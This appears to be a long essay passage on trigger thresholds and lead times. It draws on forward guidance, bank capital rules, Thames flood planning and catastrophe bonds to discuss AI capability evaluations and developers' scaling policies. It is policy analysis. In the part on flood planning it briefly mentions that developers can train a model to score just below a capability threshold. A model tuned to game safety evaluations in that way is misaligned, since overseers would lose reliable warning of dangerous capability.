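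Vague guidance made no noticeable difference. Guidance tied to economic data roughly halved the disagreement and made bonds less sensitive to news. Guidance that gave a distant date almost eliminated both the disagreement and the sensitivity. Surprisingly, guidance that gave a near date made bonds more sensitive to news and did not reduce disagreement. The researchers attribute this to investors relying less on their own information when they hear from the central bank, so that market prices reflect less of it. A weak announcement can therefore remove more information from prices than it adds.

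Giving a distant date was the most effective way to make people certain about future interest rates. The Bank of England likewise warned that people find conditional guidance harder to use, because they must know the indicator's current value and guess where it will go next. With a condition, everyone who has to prepare for the change must forecast its date themselves. But the comparison may overstate the advantage of dates, because central banks chose their type of guidance. A bank is more likely to name a distant date when the economy looks certain to stay weak, and forecasters would then agree anyway.

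Central banks also had goals other than certainty. A bank that names a date may have to choose between breaking its word and following a policy that no longer suits the economy. Ben Broadbent, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in March 2022 that central banks had seldom made true Odyssean promises, perhaps because they are hard to make credible. Most guidance had been a conditional forecast of the bank's own behaviour.

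### The Fed's 2020 promise

The Fed came closer to a binding promise during the Covid pandemic. In September 2020 it said it expected to keep its rate near zero until employment reached the highest level it thought sustainable, and inflation had risen to 2% and was on course to exceed 2% moderately for some time.

Inflation passed 2% in spring 2021 and kept rising. The Fed did not yet think employment had recovered, and it did not raise its rate until March 2022. By then unemployment was 3.8% and consumer prices were 7.9% higher than a year earlier.

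The 2012 thresholds allowed the Fed to raise its rate once any one condition was met, so a high enough inflation forecast would have been sufficient even if unemployment was still 7%. The 2020 promise kept the guidance in place until all its conditions were met. Requiring all the conditions instead of any one can delay a response by years. If three independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met by a certain date, the chance that at least one is met is 87.5%, but the chance that all three are met is 12.5%.

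The Fed also waited for observed inflation to rise, whereas in 2012 it had used a projection. The Bank of England had rejected current inflation as an indicator in 2013 because interest rates take a long time to affect prices. Waiting for an observation reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to act.

It is not clear how much of the delay the guidance caused. Fed officials and many outside economists expected the inflation to fade largely on its own, so the Fed might have waited anyway. Wieladek and Weale point out that the Fed's bond purchases also make the effects of this guidance hard to isolate. But the Fed had set no numerical limit on inflation that would have forced it to reconsider sooner. In August 2025, after a review of its framework, it abandoned the strategy of letting inflation exceed 2% to make up for earlier shortfalls.

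### From thresholds to scenarios

Central banks' inflation forecasts are conditional too, because they assume a path for the bank's own interest rate. In August 2013 the Bank of England assumed that Bank Rate would stay at 0.5%, but said it did not think this the most likely path. By February 2014 it was using the path that market prices implied. When a central bank forecasts above-target inflation on the market path, it is therefore partly hinting that the rates investors expect are too low, which people will miss if they read the forecast as a plain dated one.

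The Bank's forecasts missed much of the inflation of the early 2020s, and in July 2023 it announced a review under Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Fed when it adopted its thresholds. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended that the Bank put less emphasis on its central forecast and stop publishing fan charts, which show a range of outcomes as widening coloured bands. He recommended that it instead publish alternative scenarios to show how it would respond if the economy took a different course.

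*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. The case for scenarios therefore does not depend on the Bank being unusually bad at forecasting. If other methods do no better, a central bank has good reason to explain what it would do when its forecast fails.

*Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision*, a 2013 article in the trade journal Central Banking, had already criticised the Bank for asking investors to watch one indicator when it could have set out several ways the economy might recover. A scenario can describe unemployment, productivity and wages together. One in which unemployment fell to 7% early but wages stayed weak would have prepared people for what the Bank did in 2014.

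The Bank and the European Central Bank have since used scenarios for current risks. In May 2025 the Bank published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. The following month the European Central Bank published scenarios for milder and more severe outcomes of the trade dispute with the United States.

Scenarios explain more than a threshold does, but they commit the bank to less. The economy will never match a published scenario exactly, so a bank that departs from one can always point to some difference. Scenario-based guidance on Bank Rate may also increase the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, as Wieladek argues in *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell's collection of economists' responses to the proposals.

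### How far the comparison with AI holds

Central banks could safely use thresholds that only led to a review because they still had objectives set by law. When unemployment approached 7%, the Bank of England had a 2% inflation target and a government-set remit against which Parliament and the public could judge its next decision. An AI developer that reviews its policy after a model crosses a capability threshold may have no comparable legal duty, and it has a commercial reason to release the model. The same flexibility is therefore riskier in a company's policy, unless a law sets the review's objective.

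Failing to act also has different consequences in the two cases. The central banks promised not to raise rates until a threshold was reached, so if they did nothing afterwards, rates stayed low. AI developers usually promise to add safeguards once a threshold is reached. If the review ends without a decision, the developer continues without those safeguards.

Central banks also have much better data than AI evaluators. An independent statistics office publishes unemployment figures every month, and economists have decades of evidence about how unemployment relates to inflation. The Bank of England still misjudged what 7% unemployment meant. AI evaluators have a short series of changing tests, often run by the company whose product is being tested, and very little evidence linking any score to actual harm. They should expect to set some thresholds in the wrong place, which is a reason to have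 a revision process in place before a model gets close to one.

A central bank controls its interest rate, so it can change the rate at its next meeting and reverse the change later if it was a mistake. A developer can delay its own model but not a competitor's, and nobody can recall model weights once other people have downloaded them. Safeguards can also take months to build. The Fed corrected its late start in 2022 by raising rates quickly, at some cost to borrowers. There might be no comparable remedy for a late response to a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

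Time inconsistency carries over best from central banking to AI governance. A developer that promises restraint can gain trust, and perhaps lighter regulation, years before the promise costs it any revenue. When a model crosses the threshold that triggers the promise, the developer has already had those benefits, and keeping its word now means losing revenue. Central banks can't bind themselves in advance either, so they rely on their reputations. Campbell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2007, market expectations of the Fed's rate a year ahead typically differed from a simple rule by only about 0.09 percentage points. Investors had learned the Fed's reaction function by watching it make about eight scheduled decisions a year. A developer may face only a handful of decisions about dangerous capabilities, and even the first could matter a great deal.

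## Choosing an indicator, a threshold and a lead time

An AI developer has few chances to learn from a badly placed threshold, so it has to work out beforehand how much evidence should count as a warning and how early the warning must come.

### How much evidence justifies a response

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm imposes costly safeguards on a safe model, and a miss lets a dangerous model through without them. Let C be the cost of the safeguards and L the loss they would prevent if the model is dangerous. A developer that adds them pays C whether or not the danger is real. A developer that doesn't add them loses L if the model is dangerous, so its expected loss is *p* × L, where *p* is the probability of danger. Adding the safeguards is cheaper on average when *p* × L is greater than C, which gives the cost-loss rule:

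act if *p* > C/L

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, states the same test in words, saying that the reduction in expected damage from safeguards should outweigh their cost plus any delay to the technology's benefits.

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 45 in 140, or 32%, chance of being dangerous. That justifies safeguards if C/L is 0.2 but not if it is 0.5.

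A model that tests negative still has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous, because 5 of the 860 unflagged models are dangerous. The test is therefore useful only if C/L is between 0.6% and 32%. If C/L is below 0.6%, every model should have safeguards whatever its result, and if it is above 32%, none should.

The developer can also move the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold on the same test flags only half of the dangerous models but just 2% of the safe ones. The table shows the total cost for 1,000 models if each dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units.

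| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if safeguards cost 20 | If they cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Safeguards for every model | 950 | 0 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Safeguards above the lower mark | 95 | 5 | 3,300 | 7,500 |
| Safeguards above the higher mark | 19 | 25 | 3,380 | 4,700 |

With the more expensive safeguards, the best policy misses half of the dangerous models. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous model and how bad it is to apply safeguards to a safe one, so it can't be chosen from the test alone.

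Whether a positive result justifies safeguards also depends on the share of models that were dangerous to begin with. If that share were 20% instead of 5%, a positive result at the lower threshold would mean a 69% chance that the model is dangerous, which would justify even the more expensive safeguards. Two regulators who agree on the test, the result and the costs can therefore still disagree about what to do if they estimate that share differently.

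For AI, every number in this calculation is a guess. Nobody has a large sample of models known to be dangerous on which to measure a test's error rates. Karnofsky looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and accepts that judging this will always involve guesswork.

L is also smaller than the total damage an AI system could do, because it should exclude harm that the safeguards would fail to stop and harm that other people would prevent anyway. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where banks would probably improve their detection after the first incidents. If safeguards stop only half of the harm, the required probability doubles, from 20% to 40% in the numerical example, and a 32% chance of danger would no longer be enough.

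### Cheap tests and hard tests

A developer can reduce both kinds of cost by running a cheap test on every model and a harder one on the models that the first test flags. Karnofsky calls the hardest practical test a "limit eval". For biological weapons, it might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, but a model that cannot do the easier parts of the task will almost certainly fail, so developers can rule out most weak models with quick tests of those parts.

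The cheap first test should have few misses, since nobody will retest the models it clears. False alarms matter less. If the developer gave the 140 flagged models a second test with the same error rates, that test would flag about 40 dangerous models and 10 safe ones. A model flagged by both tests would have an 81% chance of being dangerous. This assumes that the tests' errors are unrelated. Two written virology exams would probably misclassify many of the same models, so the second would add less information.

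The eight-week trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI was close to a limit eval. A developer that waits for evidence of this quality has less time to respond.

### How early the threshold must be

A conditional policy can work only if:

time to detect + time to respond < time from threshold to harm

Detection includes waiting for the next test, running it and agreeing on what the result means. The response includes designing, building and checking the safeguards. To compare the time these steps take with the time left before harm, somebody has to estimate how fast the indicator is moving.

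METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of that speed. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to complete half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 through 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they now double about every 3.6 months.

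If an indicator keeps doubling at a steady rate, the highest safe threshold is:

threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed / doubling time)

The time needed includes both detection and response. For a safeguard that takes 12 months, the divisor is 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, so the threshold must be about a tenth of the dangerous level. If detection takes another two months, the threshold must be about a fifteenth of that level. The table shows how far below the dangerous level a threshold must be at different speeds.

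| Time needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the margin needed for the same lead time. A developer that chose a 3.3-fold margin when the doubling time was seven months had 12 months to respond. If the doubling time halves, the same margin gives it about six months, even though its policy has not changed.

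Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of expert work. Nobody knows the real figure, or whether there is one. At the current pace of progress, a safeguard that takes 12 months to build would need a threshold of 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models already reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At the same pace, they would reach 160 hours in about nine months, so a developer that started work on the safeguard today would finish about three months late.

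Even a conditional policy needs a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Setting the 16-hour threshold requires one for the year after a model reaches it, though not a prediction of when that will happen.

Forecasts of speed can be wrong too. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, they were still growing about tenfold a year. A policy can allow for such errors by stating its margin in months and requiring the developer to recalculate the threshold whenever the estimate of speed changes.

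The measured growth rate of time horizons is at least more reliable than their measured level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time were 10% shorter than estimated, a tenfold margin would give a little under 11 months of lead time instead of 12. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If models were 2.3 times closer to a dangerous level than they seemed, the developer would lose more than four months of lead time.

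### If progress jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but developers release models one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Even a forecaster who assumed a doubling time of 3.6 months would have expected only about eight hours.

Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers anything from almost no progress to more than a year's progress at the current pace. The top of the interval was about 12 times the bottom, a wider range than the tenfold margin that a 12-month safeguard needs.

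If capability jumps from below the threshold to above the dangerous level in a single new model, there is no lead time. Testing partly trained models would reveal some jumps earlier. The developer could also build safeguards before any test shows they are needed, and clearly should when they are cheap. Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are expensive or take a long time to prepare, and would introduce quick, cheap ones as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible.

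Another option is to stop until the safeguards are ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. A pause makes up for too small a margin, provided the developer finds the problem before the model does harm, but it does not restrain a competitor whose model makes the same jump a month later.

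### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon is only a proxy for danger. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks used to measure it mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. METR has found similar growth in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a regulator can't infer from a time horizon of 27 hours on software tasks how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

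Even on METR's own tasks, the average doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous task were among those it always completed, a three-hour threshold would be triggered too late.

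Equal multiples of task length can also represent unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. At the lower end of the scale, a tenfold margin could have represented very little added difficulty.

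The indicator may also give false alarms. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's doubling rate, a threshold meant for real work but measured by the extrapolated figures could therefore be crossed 18 months too early. That would burden developers and their customers, but it would also provide a margin against errors that make the alarm come too late.

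This speed may not apply to other dangers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have deliberately sought improvement. A regulator who used the 3.6-month figure to set a threshold for biology would be assuming that progress there is equally fast. The cautious course is to measure each field separately and to use the fastest plausible speed until there are enough results.

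METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that its older tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It also doesn't test every model. In spring 2026, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had just judged to have reached its High threshold for cyber capability. A law that relied on METR's published figures would not have covered that model.

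### The margins developers have used

AI developers' early frameworks measured progress between tests mainly by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, a training run of the same size that uses it counts as twice the effective compute. A developer can estimate effective compute before a model exists and plan its tests accordingly.

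The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment once a model showed the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to risk. It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, since these can make a model more capable without a larger training run. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

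The interval between tests uses up part of any safety margin. Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the tests were meant to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model could fall just short of the warning level at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving only a 1.5-fold margin. If effective compute grew tenfold a year (an invented figure), that margin would last about two months, which is not long enough to build a difficult safeguard. Anthropic would then have had to rely on the policy's commitment to pause.

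Anthropic replaced this policy with a substantially different one in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also sets a threshold for the speed of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capability progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

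Adding a threshold for the speed of progress is sensible, because faster progress shortens the lead time that every other threshold gives. If the doubling time halved just after a developer had started work on a safeguard that takes 12 months to build, it would have six months to finish instead of 12.

METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous 12 months. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the new threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

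On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Relying on expected models gives a developer more lead time, but it makes the condition partly a forecast, so a company could avoid the response by forecasting less progress.

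The announcement may still have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Evaluators can take months to settle a question like that, and at the pace of progress METR reports, a delay of 3.6 months halves whatever margin is left.

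*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up. The pause gives the company more time to prepare for misuse by customers, but it does not by itself slow research that uses unreleased models, which is where the acceleration comes from. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had already promised a separate policy on the pace of development.

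### Planning for a rising Thames

Flood planners have worked with lead times for much longer. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and co-authors set out a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners list the available actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, such as a sea level too high for a flood wall. They then map the possible sequences of actions, start with ones that keep later choices open, and watch for signs that they need to switch.

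London was already using a similar approach. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, launched its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The estuary's defences include the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, along with eight other major barriers and more than 330 km of walls and embankments.

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) describes the method behind the plan. Each major piece of work has a lead time and a decision point, and planners set the decision point early enough to allow for uncertainty. They review the plan if the indicators depart significantly from its assumptions. They may then keep the same works and change the timing, or choose different works.

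The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* lists as indicators the number of people, homes and businesses in the estuary, the state of wildlife habitats and the condition of the defences. The Agency also tracks the rate of sea-level rise, climate projections and government policy. It checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten.

The largest decision is what to do about the Barrier. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets out four options. The Environment Agency could improve the existing Barrier, improve it and add places to store flood water, build a new one, or build a new one with locks, which would let ships through even if the gates had to close very often. Under the Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, it is to review the options by 2030, and the chosen one must be in place by 2070. The Agency will also stop closing the Barrier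 for smaller river floods, which should make the Barrier last longer and leave more time to replace it.

The reviews have changed the plan's timing. The Agency completed its first review of the indicators in 2016 and a fuller one in 2021. For the second, researchers assembled some of the longest sea-level records in the UK and found that sea-level rise was rapidly accelerating, according to University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the Barrier was then brought forward by 15 years, to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's replacement was brought forward from 2050 to 2040, according to Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The Agency published a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026.

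The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project* says that some defences need raising earlier than planners had thought and that upgrading them will take "significantly longer", so both sides of the timing condition had worsened. The plan remained workable despite these errors because the Agency discovered them decades before the deadlines. The plan still uses dates, which the Agency calculates from the thresholds, the lead times and the rate of sea level rise, and recalculates when any of these change.

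The method suits the Thames better than AI mainly because the sea rises little in the five years between the Agency's reviews. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100,000-fold in that time. Five years is a sixth of the 30 years between choosing a replacement for the Barrier and having it in place. For an AI safeguard that takes 12 months to put in place, the same proportion would mean a review every two months.

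Acceleration is also easier to absorb. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, a 30-year project must start when the water is 15 cm below the level at which the old defences fail. If the rise doubles in speed, the project must start 30 cm below that level. Doubling the speed of the sea doubles the margin, whereas doubling the speed of AI progress squares it. (The rates of sea-level rise are invented.)

Engineers can also measure the water level directly, and they know fairly well how high it must be to flood a street. AI evaluators have to infer danger from a model's performance on artificial tasks, and the developer may keep the most useful evidence secret. Developers can also train a model to score just below a threshold, whereas a flood plan doesn't change the sea level.

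## Triggers that missed the danger or came too late

Most triggers depend on a less direct measurement than the level of the Thames. A lagging indicator moves only after the danger has grown, which leaves less time to respond. An indicator can also stay normal while the harm it stands for arrives, which insurers call basis risk. And if a rule requires several conditions to be met, the response has to wait for the last one. Banks, hurricanes and epidemics provide examples with known results, which AI policy doesn't have yet.

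### Bank capital as a late warning

A bank's capital is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes. It absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. After hundreds of American savings banks collapsed in the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for acting too slowly. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls.

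The table shows the system as *Bank Regulation* (2011) described it. That report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The first two ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and the leverage ratio uses unweighted assets. Tier 1 is the capital best able to absorb losses. Regulators have since raised some of these ratios.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage | Main consequence |
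|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as replacing managers |
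| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | – | – | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank has to pass every test to count as adequately capitalised, so failing any one of them is enough to start the process.

The 2008 financial crisis was the system's first serious test. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without falling into those categories first, so the trigger flagged 92% of the banks that failed. It also gave few clear false alarms. Of the 299 flagged banks that didn't fail, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were open and in reasonable health.

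The test was accurate by the measures in the previous section, but its main purpose was to protect the deposit insurance fund, and all 270 flagged banks that failed caused losses to the fund. Their median loss was 27.7% of assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that failed without a warning. After the GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the flagged banks' losses were one to three percentage points lower, a difference that could easily have been chance.

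The warnings came too late to do much good. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters before failing. When borrowers stop paying, the damage shows up first in the quality of a bank's loans, then in its earnings, and only later in its capital. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1% at similar healthy banks. The GAO also built a statistical model from several such indicators that could pick out the banks the capital trigger missed. Using data from early 2008, it gave those banks about a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

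Regulators had often noticed the trouble themselves. The GAO looked at 252 failed banks and found that 82.5% had been on a watch list within two years of failing. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But the early indicators led only to a review, so being on a watch list didn't oblige anyone to act. Only the late indicator did, and the GAO found that regulators often did nothing, or acted only in the last days.

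The trigger may still have helped. The GAO compared only banks that had already failed, so its comparison leaves out any that built up extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. Officials said that many banks did this. They also said that the 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. An earlier trigger would force some healthy banks to raise capital or cut lending unnecessarily.

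### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2011 the GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. They considered it but, according to the GAO's *Bank Regulation* report of April 2023, never added any. By then Silicon Valley Bank had failed while still officially well capitalised.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. Suppose a ten-year bond pays 1.5% a year and market rates rise to 4%. A buyer would now pay only about 80% of the bond's face value. But if a bank declares that it will hold the bond to maturity, accounting rules let it ignore the fall in value, and its capital ratio doesn't change. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of these unrecognised losses, against about $16 billion of equity.

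Silicon Valley Bank would not have had to realize the losses on these bonds as long as depositors kept their money in the bank. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that, so no process with a 90-day deadline could have responded in time.

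Supervisors had seen some of the problems. They downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that August, but had not finished it when the bank failed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports an estimated cost of $20 billion to the insurance fund. GAO again argued for triggers based on factors such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management, and suggested that Congress could write them into law. An interest rate trigger could have worked here, since rates had been rising for a year. Poor management would be much harder to turn into a number that a bank couldn't dispute.

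An AI rule triggered by a set number of reported attacks or injuries would lag in the same way. Capability tests should give more warning, but their link to harm is less certain, as the virology trial showed. Regulators often have to choose between an early indicator that may not predict harm and a late one that is hard to dispute.

### Credit Suisse's bonds

Credit Suisse failed nine days after Silicon Valley Bank, and its capital ratio also looked healthy. It had issued Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if the bank gets into serious trouble, so that bondholders help absorb its losses.

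Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-Down and Conversion Triggers* (2023), a law firm's briefing, explains that the bonds had two kinds of trigger. The numerical trigger applied if the bank's core capital fell below 7% of its risk-weighted assets (5.125% for some of the bonds). The other applied if the regulator judged that a write-down was necessary to prevent insolvency, or that the bank would have failed without extraordinary public support.

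The numerical trigger was far from being met. The core capital ratio was 14.1% at the end of 2022, according to a company filing reproduced by CapEdge, and would have had to halve to meet the trigger. But customers were withdrawing their money because they no longer trusted the bank, which a capital ratio doesn't measure. Slaughter and May had noted that many banks would cease to be viable before they reached the numerical trigger, so the drafters had good reason to include a second trigger.

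On March 19, 2023, as part of UBS's rescue takeover of Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write down to zero all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, still received shares in UBS. FINMA (2023) gave two grounds for the order. The state had guaranteed emergency loans to the bank, which FINMA said met the bonds' contractual condition about public support, and the government had passed an emergency ordinance that day authorising a write-down.

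About 3,000 bondholders challenged the write-off order in some 360 cases. On October 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court decided the first of them and revoked the order. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) sets out the reasoning. The bank still met its capital requirements, and the state's loans had supplied cash rather than capital. Since the bonds existed to restore capital, the court held that such support didn't meet the condition for writing them off. It also found the emergency provision unconstitutional.

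A legal commentary, cdbf.ch's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, argues that this reading is too formal, because a bank that has lost everyone's confidence may need far more capital than the rules require, and Credit Suisse could not have raised it alone. The commentary counts the write-down as part of a cushion of about 25 billion francs, without which UBS might not have agreed to the merger. But it also mentions that Credit Suisse itself had said in an email that afternoon that the bonds' terms did not permit a write-down.

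The court left open whether the bondholders should get their money back. FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) put the other cases on hold until the appeal is decided. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three bondholders access to confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). In July a US appeals court rejected a bondholders' suit against Switzerland because the state had acted as a regulator rather than as a private participant in the market, as Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026) reports.

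The Supreme Court has since backed the authorities in related disputes. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) analyses a decision that upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue. In October the court also ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled bonuses for the bank's senior managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). That ruling overturned a judgment by the lower court that had also sided with the bondholders in their separate case. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) says the Supreme Court thought the lower court had read the law too narrowly. The bond case was still pending on October 22, and a ruling on bonuses doesn't settle what a bond contract means.

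Officials' judgement made up for a poor indicator, and the rescue went ahead. But more than three years later, it is still unclear whether they had the power to do what they did. If an AI law lets a regulator step in when a model looks dangerous but has not crossed any threshold, the law should define that power clearly. A developer ordered to withdraw a profitable model would have as much reason to sue as the bondholders did.

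### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

A catastrophe bond works much like the Credit Suisse bonds, except that the danger is a natural disaster. Investors put up money and earn interest. If a defined disaster occurs, they lose some or all of the money and the insured country gets it.

The World Bank issued such a bond for Jamaica in spring 2024, worth $150 million and covering four hurricane seasons. Payment depends on a storm's central air pressure, which is lower in stronger hurricanes, and not on the damage. The contract divides the area around the island into boxes and sets pressure levels for them. If a storm's pressure falls to the set level while its centre is inside a box, the bond pays, and lower pressure can mean a larger payment.

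Weather agencies measure the pressure within hours, and neither Jamaica nor the investors can influence it. Assessing damage takes much longer and leads to disputes. The disadvantage of using pressure is basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match the damage, because damage also depends on rain, the height of the sea, and whether the strongest winds hit a town or pass offshore.

In July 2024, within weeks of the bond's start, Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica as a Category 4 storm, the second-highest rating. It tore off roofs, ruined crops and cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers. The bond paid nothing, because the storm's pressure did not fall to the required level in any of the boxes it crossed.

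Hurricane Melissa hit western Jamaica on October 28, 2025 as a Category 5 storm, with a central pressure of about 892 millibars. That was among the lowest pressures ever recorded for an Atlantic hurricane at landfall, and low enough to trigger a full payment. The World Bank announced the $150 million payout within about two weeks.

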